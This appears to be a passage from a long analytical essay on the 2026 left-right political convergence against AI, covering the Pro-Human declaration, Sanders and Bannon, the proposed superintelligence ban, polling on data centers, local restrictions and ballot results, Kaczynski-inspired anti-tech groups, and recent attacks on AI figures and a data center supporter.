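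The statement opened by acknowledging that AI tools could bring great gains in health and prosperity. Its conditions for ending the ban include a consensus among scientists, which someone who rejected modern science would be unlikely to accept as a test. The conditions may be impossible to meet, which would make the ban permanent, but it would still cover only superintelligence.

The second statement, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. It contains 33 principles under five headings. Dawn reports that the American Federation of Teachers (a union) and the progressive group Public Citizen signed it alongside Bannon.

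The declaration uses the language of both left and right. It opposes AI monopolies, government bailouts and legal immunity for AI companies, which are familiar targets of the left. It also defends family, friendship and faith communities, and echoes the conservative complaint about transhumanism by warning of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Either side could support several of its other demands, such as an off-switch for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

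The declaration affirms modern values. It endorses "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that would help create "unprecedented health and prosperity". It defends individual liberty and free speech, and criticizes monopolies for stifling innovation and endangering entrepreneurship. It also calls for companies to test chatbots before release, on the model of drug regulation. Much of this is incompatible with the argument of Kingsnorth's book.

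None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions unions, climate change, data centers, immigration or China. The declaration calls for the prosperity from AI to be "shared broadly" but doesn't specify whether that means taxes, public ownership or cheaper goods. Signatories endorse only the "spirit" of the principles, so signing doesn't commit them to supporting any particular law.

In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters supported human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. This is weak evidence of support for the whole program because the poll asked people to choose between opposing statements, and very few people would choose a future with no human oversight. The poll also didn't measure what they would give up for that oversight.

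### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Several hundred people attended the event, which the Future of Life Institute also organized. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026) describes the assembly's purpose as persuading Congress to act faster.

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both attacked the power of the technology industry. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", a word Sanders has used for years. Sanders said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue and called it "as American as apple pie".

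Sanders and Bannon proposed nearly opposite ways of dealing with China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home, and to let no American chips go to China. They also disagreed about who should act. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), Bannon thought Congress would take too long and called for executive action. Sanders blamed Congress for inaction under both parties, but was about to introduce a bill there.

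A treaty requires some trust in the other side, or at least a way to check on it, and Bannon's plan assumes neither is available. So Sanders and Bannon had different purposes even for the one thing they clearly shared, the wish to slow AI down. Sanders wanted the United States and China to slow down together, while Bannon wanted China to fall behind first.

The assembly had little visible effect on Trump, who told the United Nations a week later that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The assembly may have had more effect on Democrats. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after Sanders spoke, though she could well have been planning to do so anyway.

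### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders had announced his own plan on September 3. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill on September 23.

According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would:

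- ban superintelligence permanently;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department has written safety rules;
- dissolve companies that break the ban, and imprison individuals for up to 20 years;
- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

It goes well beyond the October 2025 statement, which would lift the ban if scientists and the public agreed. Its definition of superintelligence is also much broader than usual. According to the summary, the definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could carry out a plan to disempower humanity. A system that merely matched people at many tasks would qualify, and a company could argue for years about whether its current model already does.

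Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Read strictly, a ban on the capacity to deceive could cover ordinary chatbots.

The sponsors of the bill to ban artificial superintelligence do not oppose AI in general. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The proposed department would approve advanced systems for release, much as regulators approve new drugs. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports support from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who presumably want to keep building some kinds of AI.

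Left and right had shared a stage, but the right did not rally to the bill in September. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill does have one thing for Bannon, as it lists export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad. But Sanders and Casar would use them to enforce a worldwide ban, whereas Bannon wants to keep American technology for Americans.

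### Did somebody manufacture the alliance?

Critics suspect that the left-right alliance exists mainly because advocates of AI safety built it. The role of the Future of Life Institute, which ran both statements and the assembly, lends this suspicion some support. The institute had already organized the 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. In March 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and Governor DeSantis told Florida agencies to work with it on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Its president, Max Tegmark, was one of three experts whom Sanders chose to brief senators privately, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). The institute has the money for such work, having received a very large gift in 2021 from the cryptocurrency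 developer Vitalik Buterin.

Humans First, a newer campaign group, has separate organizers for the left and the right, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Alexander McCoy, a climate advocate who helped organize events for Kamala Harris, leads the left-wing coalitions, and Amy Kremer, who co-founded Women for Trump, leads the conservative ones. The group has evidently found that the two sides need different approaches. At an event that Spitfire News attended, the audience seemed mostly liberal and all three organizers who spoke came from the left. Joe Allen, Bannon's former correspondent, sat in a back corner and didn't speak.

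The charge fairly describes how the national events came about. Organizers wrote the texts, chose the speakers and left out subjects that would have driven half of the speakers away. But every political coalition needs organizers, and nobody has shown that Sanders or Bannon said anything he didn't believe. Bannon and Allen were attacking transhumanism long before the New Orleans meeting.

The charge also can't explain the public's attitude. The institute could bring Bannon to a conference, but it could not have produced the votes against data centers in small towns that Trump won easily. Those votes are much better evidence of a popular movement, although voters were asked only about building a data center.

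### Data centers in the polls

Majorities in both parties oppose data centers near their homes, and this opposition grew quickly. In March 2025, the polling company Change Research found that 51 percent of registered voters supported building data centers in their local area and 26 percent opposed it. By April 2026, about 25 percent supported it and 65 percent opposed it, according to the company's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). TechRadar (2026) reports an August poll of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap Pro, a research service that tracks energy projects, in which 75 percent opposed a data center near their community.

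The level of opposition to local data centers that polls find depends on the question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports 61 percent opposition for June and July, but a quarter of respondents chose "neither support nor oppose". Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* describes a July poll by Public First for Politico that asked about construction within three miles and found far less opposition. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Democrats and Republicans differ most in how strongly they feel.

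| Poll (2026) | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | Strongly oppose one in own area | 56 | 39 |
| Change Research, April | Oppose one in own area | 73–76 | 53–55 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Oppose one in own area | 69 | 54 |
| Public First, July | Oppose one within three miles | 53 (Harris voters) | 33 (Trump voters) |
| Change Research, April | Support building them nationally | 23–24 | 47–52 |

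The last row matters most for whether the two sides share reasons. About half of Republican voters want the country to build data centers, yet more than half oppose one in their own area. Most Democrats oppose both. A Republican and a Democrat can therefore ask for the same zoning vote even though the Republican wants the data center built elsewhere and the Democrat doesn't want it built at all. The Inquirer (2026), a Philadelphia newspaper, found the same division in August. Six in ten likely Pennsylvania voters opposed building AI data centers in the United States, but just over half of Republicans supported it.

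Support for data centers has fallen among voters on both sides, but the gap between them has not narrowed. Between December 2025 and April 2026, support for building them nationally fell from 33 percent to about 24 among Democratic-leaning voters and from 56 percent to about 50 among Republican-leaning voters. The gap was 23 points in December and between 23 and 29 in April. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News that data centers "don't have a partisan friend". That is right about local opposition but not about AI itself, which Republicans had come to view more favorably again by October.

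### How much have opponents stopped?

Local opposition has delayed and ended some projects, but the headline totals overstate what it has achieved. *Q1 2026* (2026), by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch's count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion the following quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports an estimate of $64 billion in halted investment for the third quarter. Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a company may cancel for lack of money or electricity.

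The most detailed study is *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026), by Jason Miklian of the University of Oslo. Miklian matched 2,191 projects with local laws and found that local governments in 445 counties, about one in seven, had adopted 603 restrictions by October 2026, 534 of them that year. Of the 898 projects he could follow from a known announcement date, companies had started building 388 and canceled 95.

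Construction had begun on 16 percent of projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, compared with 47 percent of other projects. But most of the restricted projects were new. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their size, the difference shrank to about 8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 17 points fewer starts to 2 points more. The restrictions may therefore have had no effect on construction. Ten of the 24 canceled projects in the restricted group had been canceled before the county adopted its restriction.

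Of the 445 counties with restrictions, 256 had no recorded data center project. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) also noted governments acting before any developer had arrived. Many of the restrictions are only pauses, so they support Smith less than they first seem to. People who ban something nobody has proposed seem to be objecting to more than a nuisance, but Birmingham, Alabama, only stopped accepting applications for large data centers for 180 days so that it could write rules, and it let two existing projects continue. Independence, Missouri, exempted a project already under review. Councils that meant to keep the industry out would be unlikely to have made those exceptions.

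Both Democratic and Republican state officials have also moved to restrict data centers. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, paused state environmental permits for data centers in July for up to a year. Texas, under a Republican governor, also paused permits for large data centers. Legislators from both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Data Center Watch reports that Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban data centers. Its Democratic governor, Janet Mills, had vetoed the moratorium, although Pluribus News cites a poll in which 72 percent of Maine voters opposed data center construction. Governors of either party may find it hard to give up the investment that data centers bring.

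Congress has gone less far. In March 2026, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centers nationwide until Congress protects workers, consumers and the environment. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* reports that Sanders, while campaigning for a moratorium, granted that AI and robotics have "some positive things". The bill would do much more than most Republican opponents of local projects want, and the Republican Congress has not passed it.

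### Why people object

In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers to explain their opposition in their own words, and half mentioned the resources the centers use. When Change Research asked voters about particular worries in December, electricity prices ranked first, with 65 percent very concerned. Most of these objections have little to do with AI, and people raise many of them against other large projects.

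| Objection | Evidence | Do people also raise it against warehouses or wind farms? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use and bills | 18% of Gallup's opponents mentioned energy; about a fifth mentioned economic costs, including bills | Seldom |
| Water | 18% of Gallup's opponents | Seldom |
| Noise and pollution | 16% of Gallup's opponents | Yes, both |
| Farmland, traffic and local character | About a fifth of Gallup's opponents gave quality-of-life reasons | Yes, both |
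| Secret deals and tax breaks | Local disputes, such as the one in Waterloo, Iowa | Yes, both |
| AI itself | Most of Gallup's remaining opponents | No |

Secrecy seems to turn unease about data centers into anger. Developers often negotiate with officials in private before residents hear of a project. Miklian recounts that residents in Waterloo pressed for a pause after learning that the city had already offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centers in the United States and Canada, likewise found complaints about contested approvals and declining trust in local government.

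Several cities in California's Inland Empire paused new warehouses in the early 2020s because of trucks and diesel fumes, and rural counties have restricted wind farms to protect their landscape. People dislike data centers more, perhaps because they can compete with their neighbors for electricity and water and employ few people once built. Wind farms at least pay rent to local landowners. Miklian cites research on fracking in New York, which found that residents were more likely to win a ban where few landowners stood to earn money from gas. By the same logic, a data center that enriches one seller of land and employs a few dozen technicians will have little local support.

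Two surveys suggest that hostility to AI adds fairly little to opposition to data centers. Change Research described data centers to some voters as powering AI and to others as storing and processing information. National opposition was 55 percent with the first description and 51 percent with the second, and the difference almost vanished when the question was about the respondent's own area. In the Annenberg survey, local opposition rose by 12 points in four months while views of AI's effect on the country stayed the same. Local opposition was also nearly the same among people who never used AI (64 percent) and heavy users (60 percent), even though heavy users were much less negative about AI.

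Some people who testify at hearings could well be talking about water because they dislike AI, since a zoning board can act on noise or traffic but not on the future of humanity. That doesn't explain why people give the same answers to pollsters. A few activists connect the subjects openly. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) quotes Sharmin Hossain, who protested in Philadelphia against data centers partly because they support surveillance, including Flock cameras. Some people may also believe the worst about a data center's water use because they already distrust the company building it.

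The best evidence on motives comes from the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), which asked 2,642 adults who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate, paid to every resident, would win their support. The median answer was $10,000. In a county of median size, paying this would cost about $240 million, roughly a seventh of the average value of the projects that Data Center Watch counted in early 2026. But even $1 million would not be enough for 22 percent of respondents.

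Hypothetical prices are unreliable, and some of that 22 percent were probably protesting against the question. Still, most of the people who didn't support a data center named a price, so they resemble the farmer much more than the homesteader. Other conditions might be cheaper to meet. In a poll for Climate Power's *POLLING MEMO* (2026), voters supported data centers that run on clean energy by 25 points. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and chose the question, so the true margin may be smaller.

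### The November 2026 elections

On November 3, 2026, voters in 39 places across eight states decided 42 ballot questions about data centers, and the side favoring restrictions won every one. Miklian found that this side received between 60 and 88 percent of the vote, with a median of 77 percent. Thirty-two of the results were binding.

Trump won 29 of the 38 places that Miklian could match with 2024 presidential results. In Trenton, Ohio, he won 77 percent of the two-party vote, and almost 80 percent of voters backed restrictions on data centers two years later. If the same people voted both times, at least 74 percent of Trump's supporters there must have voted for restrictions, even if every Harris supporter did too. Harris won Granville, Ohio, with 65 percent, and 82 percent of voters there backed restrictions.

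A question usually reaches the ballot where opponents have already organized, so these places are not a random sample. The results are still striking because Trump had given Republican voters reason to vote the other way. He had attacked communities for turning down large sums of money by blocking data centers. Republicans' opinion of AI nationally seemed to follow Trump's that autumn, but voters still rejected every local project on the ballot. People probably rely less on party cues when the site is near their homes.

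AI also figured in the campaigns for Congress, in which Democrats won both houses. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Leading the Future, a fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported candidates of either party who favored light regulation. Two former congressmen, a Republican and a Democrat, set up Public First to support safety rules, and it received $20 million from Anthropic.

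Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits the earlier polls in which few voters named AI as a top issue. The new Congress is more likely to pass strong AI laws, though Trump would still have to sign them.

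### Where the partners divide

The alliance is most united when its demand is to stop or delay something, and its members start to disagree when they have to say what should happen next.

Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that he discussed the idea privately with Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in June. But many conservatives who fear a few powerful companies are even more afraid of a government that owns them.

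Unions divide the partners for a similar reason. The teachers' union that signed the Pro-Human declaration wants workers to bargain over AI, but Republicans who worry about jobs rarely want to strengthen unions in general.

Left and right also disagree about the environment, although they use many of the same words when discussing it. In the University of Virginia survey, "water" and "power" were the two most common words among opponents in both parties, but Democrats used "environment" much more. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Linley Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year, and that Democrats drove much of the increase. If a company built its own gas-fired power station so that its data center wouldn't raise anyone's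 bills, it would answer the complaint of many Republicans but give climate campaigners a new reason to object.

The partners can talk very differently to their own supporters, for example about immigration. Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate* describes Joe Allen telling a hard-right audience that data centers were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" who had already invaded other companies. Allen is a senior fellow at Humans First, whose left-wing members would be appalled by the comparison. They also want limits on AI, but his argument persuades only people who already see immigration as an invasion.

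The dispute over treaties divides left from right less neatly. Responsible Statecraft at one point called Sanders the only prominent politician seeking serious international cooperation on AI risk. Yet Steinhauser, who wouldn't endorse the Sanders–Casar bill, had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. On treaties, Sanders may be closer to some conservatives than Bannon is.

The record therefore shows that the left and right agree on measures much more often than on the reasons for them. The reasons they do share concern electricity bills, children's safety or the power of a few companies, and in the documents they sign together they look forward to better technology. They can support pausing AI or blocking a data center without first settling their other disagreements. If the Sanders–Casar bill passed, its new department would have to decide which AI systems to approve, and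 its supporters would have to agree on whether China was a partner in enforcing the ban or the main reason to resume building.

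## People who reject modern technology altogether

A small number of people want industrial society itself to end, so no law or payment would satisfy them. Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and the people who vote against data centers, by contrast, all want things that a modern government could give them. Some opponents of industrial society, like Paul Kingsnorth, withdraw from it as far as they can. Others organize to bring it down, and a few have killed people. If left and right are converging on a rejection of modernity anywhere, it should be among these opponents.

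### Kaczynski's argument

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995. The Washington Post printed his essay *Industrial Society and Its Future* in September 1995, after he promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published it. His brother recognized the ideas and went to the FBI.

In "Industrial Society and Its Future", Ted Kaczynski argued that people need to struggle for things that matter to their survival, and to succeed by their own efforts. He thought industrial society feeds people in return for obedience, so they fill their lives with careers and hobbies as substitutes for that struggle, and many end up bored or depressed.

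Kaczynski then argued that technology forms a single system. Modern medicine depends on chemistry, computing and a rich economy, so nobody can keep the medicine and throw out the rest. He thought reform also fails because each new device looks harmless when people judge it separately. The car was optional at first, but once enough people owned one, cities spread out. Now many people can't get to work without a car and have to accept licenses, insurance and traffic laws. He defined freedom as the power of a person or small group to control the life-and-death matters of their own existence. He thought technology would keep shrinking that power whoever was in government, and that only a revolution against the whole system could restore it.

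The claim about reform is the easiest to test, and it looks wrong. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they also took the lead out of gasoline. People kept their refrigerators and cars. Kaczynski's idea of freedom is also strange. A medieval peasant who owed labor to a lord and lost half their children had little control over life and death, while modern contraception gives women a kind of control that hardly anyone had before.

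Kaczynski admitted that a sudden collapse would kill many people, because the world can't feed its population without advanced technology. He also recognized that the revolution would have to be worldwide, since any country that kept its industry would dominate the others. But he believed that nobody can steer a society's development. Wrecking a system may be easier than steering it, but somebody would still have to stop people from rebuilding it.

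### Why he has readers on both sides

Radical environmentalists are drawn to Kaczynski's defense of wild nature, which he offered as an ideal to replace technology. Readers on the far right enjoy his long attack on leftists, whom he accused of feeling inferior and wanting power. Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, copied passages from Kaczynski into his own manifesto and changed some of the references to leftists to fit his enemies. Kaczynski rejected both audiences, dismissing eco-fascism as a branch of leftism and mocking green anarchists for imagining that hunter-gatherers lived in leisure and equality.

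*Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by the extremism research network GNET, cites the terrorism scholar Mauro Lubrano, who found anti-technology ideas in three violent movements. Insurrectionary anarchists see technology as a way for states and companies to dominate people. Eco-fascists combine a love of nature with racism and blame industry for uprooting peoples from their land. Eco-extremists attack on behalf of wild nature, often without hoping for a better society afterward. All three see technology as a single "mega-machine" and conclude that all of it must be dismantled.

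People who reject modern technology altogether come closest to the shared worldview in the strong claim, and they agree more about what is wrong than Sanders and Bannon do. They still want incompatible things after the collapse, because anarchists want a world without rulers and eco-fascists want an ethnic homeland.

People who reject modern technology altogether are hard to count because much of their activity is anonymous and online. GNET also distinguishes people whose whole aim is to destroy technology from those for whom this is one theme among several, and a count that combined the two would exaggerate the size of the first group. No party with seats in the US Congress or the French parliament proposes to abolish industry, which suggests that the idea has few supporters.

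### Anti-Tech Resistance

Activists in France founded Anti-Tech Resistance in 2022, drawing heavily on Kaczynski's books. They want to destroy the "technological system", meaning the interdependent technologies built since the first industrial revolution, and return to what came before it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, writes that the group, now called Anti-Tech Revolution, pursues this through legal and nonviolent means.

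The group's methods include workshops, conferences and some disruption. In November 2024 it blockaded European Cyber Week, a security event in Rennes, because the event supported military and civilian AI. The blockade may not have been legal. In February 2025 the group held a counter-summit against the AI Action Summit in Paris, and also disrupted a rival counter-summit organized by the writer Éric Sadin. Sadin had invited the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, whom the activists accused of being a pro-AI technocrat, and she canceled her talk. Two months later they disrupted an environmental summit for offering reforms that they considered fake.

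Sadin's audience had come to criticize AI, and the environmentalists wanted to limit industrial damage, but Anti-Tech Resistance treated both as opponents because they wanted to improve the system. This fits Kaczynski's view of reform, but it leaves the group with few possible allies. It calls itself nonpartisan, and in November 2025 it joined a London demonstration against digital identity cards, a cause with many supporters on the right. Some of the fiercest criticism of the group, the most openly anti-modern organization in the debate over AI, has come from the left, where French environmentalists, communists, anarchists and anti-fascists have called it reactionary.

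The group hopes for a cascading failure of industrial technology, but it is difficult to see how its conferences and protests would cause one.

### The attacks of April 2026

On April 6, 2026, someone shot at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city-county councilor who supported a data center in the Martindale-Brightwood neighborhood. Gibson's child was in the house, but nobody was hurt. CBS News published Gibson's photographs of the damage and of a note that read "No Data Centers", which is the only public evidence of a motive. A city commission had approved the project on April 1, according to Good Morning America (2026). Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that opposition to data centers was widespread in the county but had never turned violent until then. Police called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted", and had no suspect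 in the days that followed.

Four days later, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt this time either. *Criminal Complaint*, by FBI agent Villalobos (2026), describes a three-part document that police found on Moreno-Gama. The first part advocated killing, and the second, on "our impending extinction", discussed the danger of AI to humanity. The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

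Moreno-Gama faces federal charges and two state counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, the Associated Press (2026) reports. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In June, police were looking into whether a woman who had phoned his hotel had helped him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). The U.S. Attorney's Office promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

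On April 12 police arrested two people in their twenties over possible shots from a car near Altman's home, and charged them with negligent discharge of a firearm. OpenAI told Fox News that the incident was unrelated to Altman. Police gave no motive when they announced the arrests.

### One "pulse of anti-modernity"?

In *Fighting technology is futile*, published in The Spectator, Dee (2026) links these three incidents to the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and sees "a pulse of anti-modernity" in all four. In Dee's view, the attackers share an old grief about the modern world but express it in whatever vocabulary is available, so one talks about extinction and another about data centers.

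Nothing public connects the shots near Altman's home with any view of technology, so they can't be counted as a rejection of it. In Indianapolis, a gunman left a note reading "no data centers" five days after officials approved a particular data center. The gunman may reject all modern technology, but the note mentions only data centers.

Moreno-Gama's known writings point to fear of one invention, AI, though he may have had wider grievances. Dee reports that he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online, after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, where people gave up computers but still used spaceships. He also recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky spent years hoping to build a safe superintelligence,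 and favors using biotechnology to make people smarter. If Moreno-Gama's lawyer is right about the psychosis, even fear of AI may not explain much.

The Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing fits this category least well. Dee links it to efilism, a fringe philosophy which holds that all sentient life should end because life involves suffering. An efilist would object to a medieval village as much as to a modern city, and would object to a fertility clinic because it helps to create people.

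None of the four is a clear case of anti-modernity. Dee could answer that their stated reasons are only borrowed words. But if an attacker's own reasons don't count, it is hard to imagine an attack that wouldn't fit Dee's account, which also includes the school shootings at Columbine and Sandy Hook. These people may instead share a despair about the future, which Dee describes well, and people in despair can take up almost any cause.

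Another article in The Spectator describes threats against data center developers and notes that Tesla became a target after Elon Musk allied himself with the Trump administration. The cars were just as modern before that, so those attacks seem to express an objection to Musk rather than to modern technology.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

Dee reports that Moreno-Gama was active on the public chat server of PauseAI, a network that wants a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced AI. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him. After the attack PauseAI banned him and said he had never been a formal member.

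PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, has a much narrower goal than Kaczynski's. It wants a treaty that would let AI development resume once researchers can show that it is safe. Someone who wants to get rid of technology would oppose resuming development even then.

Stop AI, which activists formed in Oakland, California, in 2024, is more confrontational. It wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In late 2025 the group expelled a co-founder who had punched one of its leaders in a dispute about the organization, according to that leader. The co-founder disappeared days later. Stop AI feared he might attack OpenAI and contacted the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack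 came. The man was still missing in July 2026.

Because both groups tell people that everyone may die, they probably attract a few who are desperate. But both acted against the people who alarmed them, and the Lowy Institute treats the groups as expressions of genuine public concern, separate from extremism. Officials don't always make this distinction. The US intelligence documents that Jacobin criticized also describe "environmental extremists" as potential threats to data centers.

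### What may feed the violence

Extremism researchers agree that the danger is growing but give different reasons. In a summary of his book *Stop the Machines* for ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, Lubrano distinguishes three fears: that machines will take people's livelihoods, that they will cut people off from each other and from nature, and that they will end humanity. He associates the third with a particularly violent form of extremism. He also told The National (2025) that this extremism could last longer than other kinds because the pace of change is quickening.

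In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Jordyn Abrams, a George Washington University researcher who also wrote the GNET article, blames apocalyptic language and asks for a debate based on facts rather than fear. This explanation fits Moreno-Gama's document better than it fits the note in Indianapolis. Toning down the warnings also has a drawback if they are correct, and many of those who give them are scientists describing what they believe are the facts.

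Others, including the extremism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, blame the industry's confidence. They argue that people grow desperate when they hear that AI is both disruptive and inevitable (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). AlterNet quotes Lubrano making a related point, that if authorities don't regulate, "people affected are going to take action".

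The argument about inevitability is plausible, partly because it matches a step in Kaczynski's reasoning. Someone who believes that no vote or law can change the course of technology has to choose between giving up and breaking things. But the argument rests on expert judgment, and nobody seems to have shown that the people who carry out attacks are the ones who most often heard that technology's course is inevitable. The argument also suggests a remedy, which is to let people win sometimes, because voters who can block a data center by voting have less reason to think that only force will work.

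### How far the fringe reflects the public

GNET cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults. This doesn't show that the fear causes the support, since people who feel powerless may be prone to both. The association could also be robust even if most people who fear technology oppose violence.

Opponents of one California data center have joked about copying the accused killer of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive. In a December 2024 Emerson College poll, 68 percent of US voters called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17 percent called them acceptable, but among voters under 30, 41 percent found them acceptable. That is alarming, though the question wasn't about technology, and telling a pollster that a killing was acceptable is very different from helping with one. The political scientist Sean Westwood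 and colleagues found in 2022 that vague questions and inattentive respondents lead surveys to overstate support for political violence.

Fear of AI rarely leads to violence. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of respondents expected extinction, which would be about 47 million of the roughly 174 million registered voters in the United States in 2024. Prosecutors have accused one man of trying to kill Altman over that fear. Jacobin counts 1,416 data centers that companies had built or won approval for by 2025, many of them against local opposition. Even so, violence like the Indianapolis shooting was very unusual.

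The attacks are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary opponents of AI believe. Some of those opponents could still reject modernity, since most people who reject industrial society would never hurt anyone. But the law professor Nathaniel Persily gave a simpler explanation for ordinary anger in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026). He wrote that many Americans look at the last 20 years of technology and doubt that they will be among the winners. If they want to be among the winners, they have not given up on the modern economy.

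## What drives opposition to AI

The fifth premise of the strong claim is that rejection of modernity explains opposition to AI better than distrust, self-interest or particular harms do. These explanations imply different things about who opposes AI and when they started, so surveys can partly distinguish between them. But most surveys only show that two attitudes are correlated. Someone who distrusts AI companies may dislike AI for that reason, or may distrust the companies because they dislike AI. Experiments, in which researchers randomly vary one factor and measure the effect, are better evidence of causes, but there are few of them.

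### Fear for jobs

If people oppose AI because they expect it to take jobs, worry should rise as that expectation rises. McClain and Park report that 71 percent of US adults told Pew in June 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in August 2024. Only 5 percent expected more jobs. In the same two surveys, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose by only 1 point (Pew Research Center, 2026), which is weak support for the idea that expected job losses drive opposition.

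The age groups fit it better.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 (%) | Change since 2024 (points) | More concerned than excited, 2026 (%) | Change since 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 73 | +12 | 55 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 74 | +8 | 51 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 72 | +3 | 47 | −9 |
| 65 and over | 63 | +5 | 59 | 0 |

The four groups rank in the same order by how far they moved toward expecting job losses and by how far they moved toward concern. This would happen by chance once in 24 tries, and some of the smaller changes could be noise, so the match is only suggestive. Expecting job losses also can't explain why people over 65 are the most concerned, since they are the least likely to expect them, so retired people evidently worry about something else.

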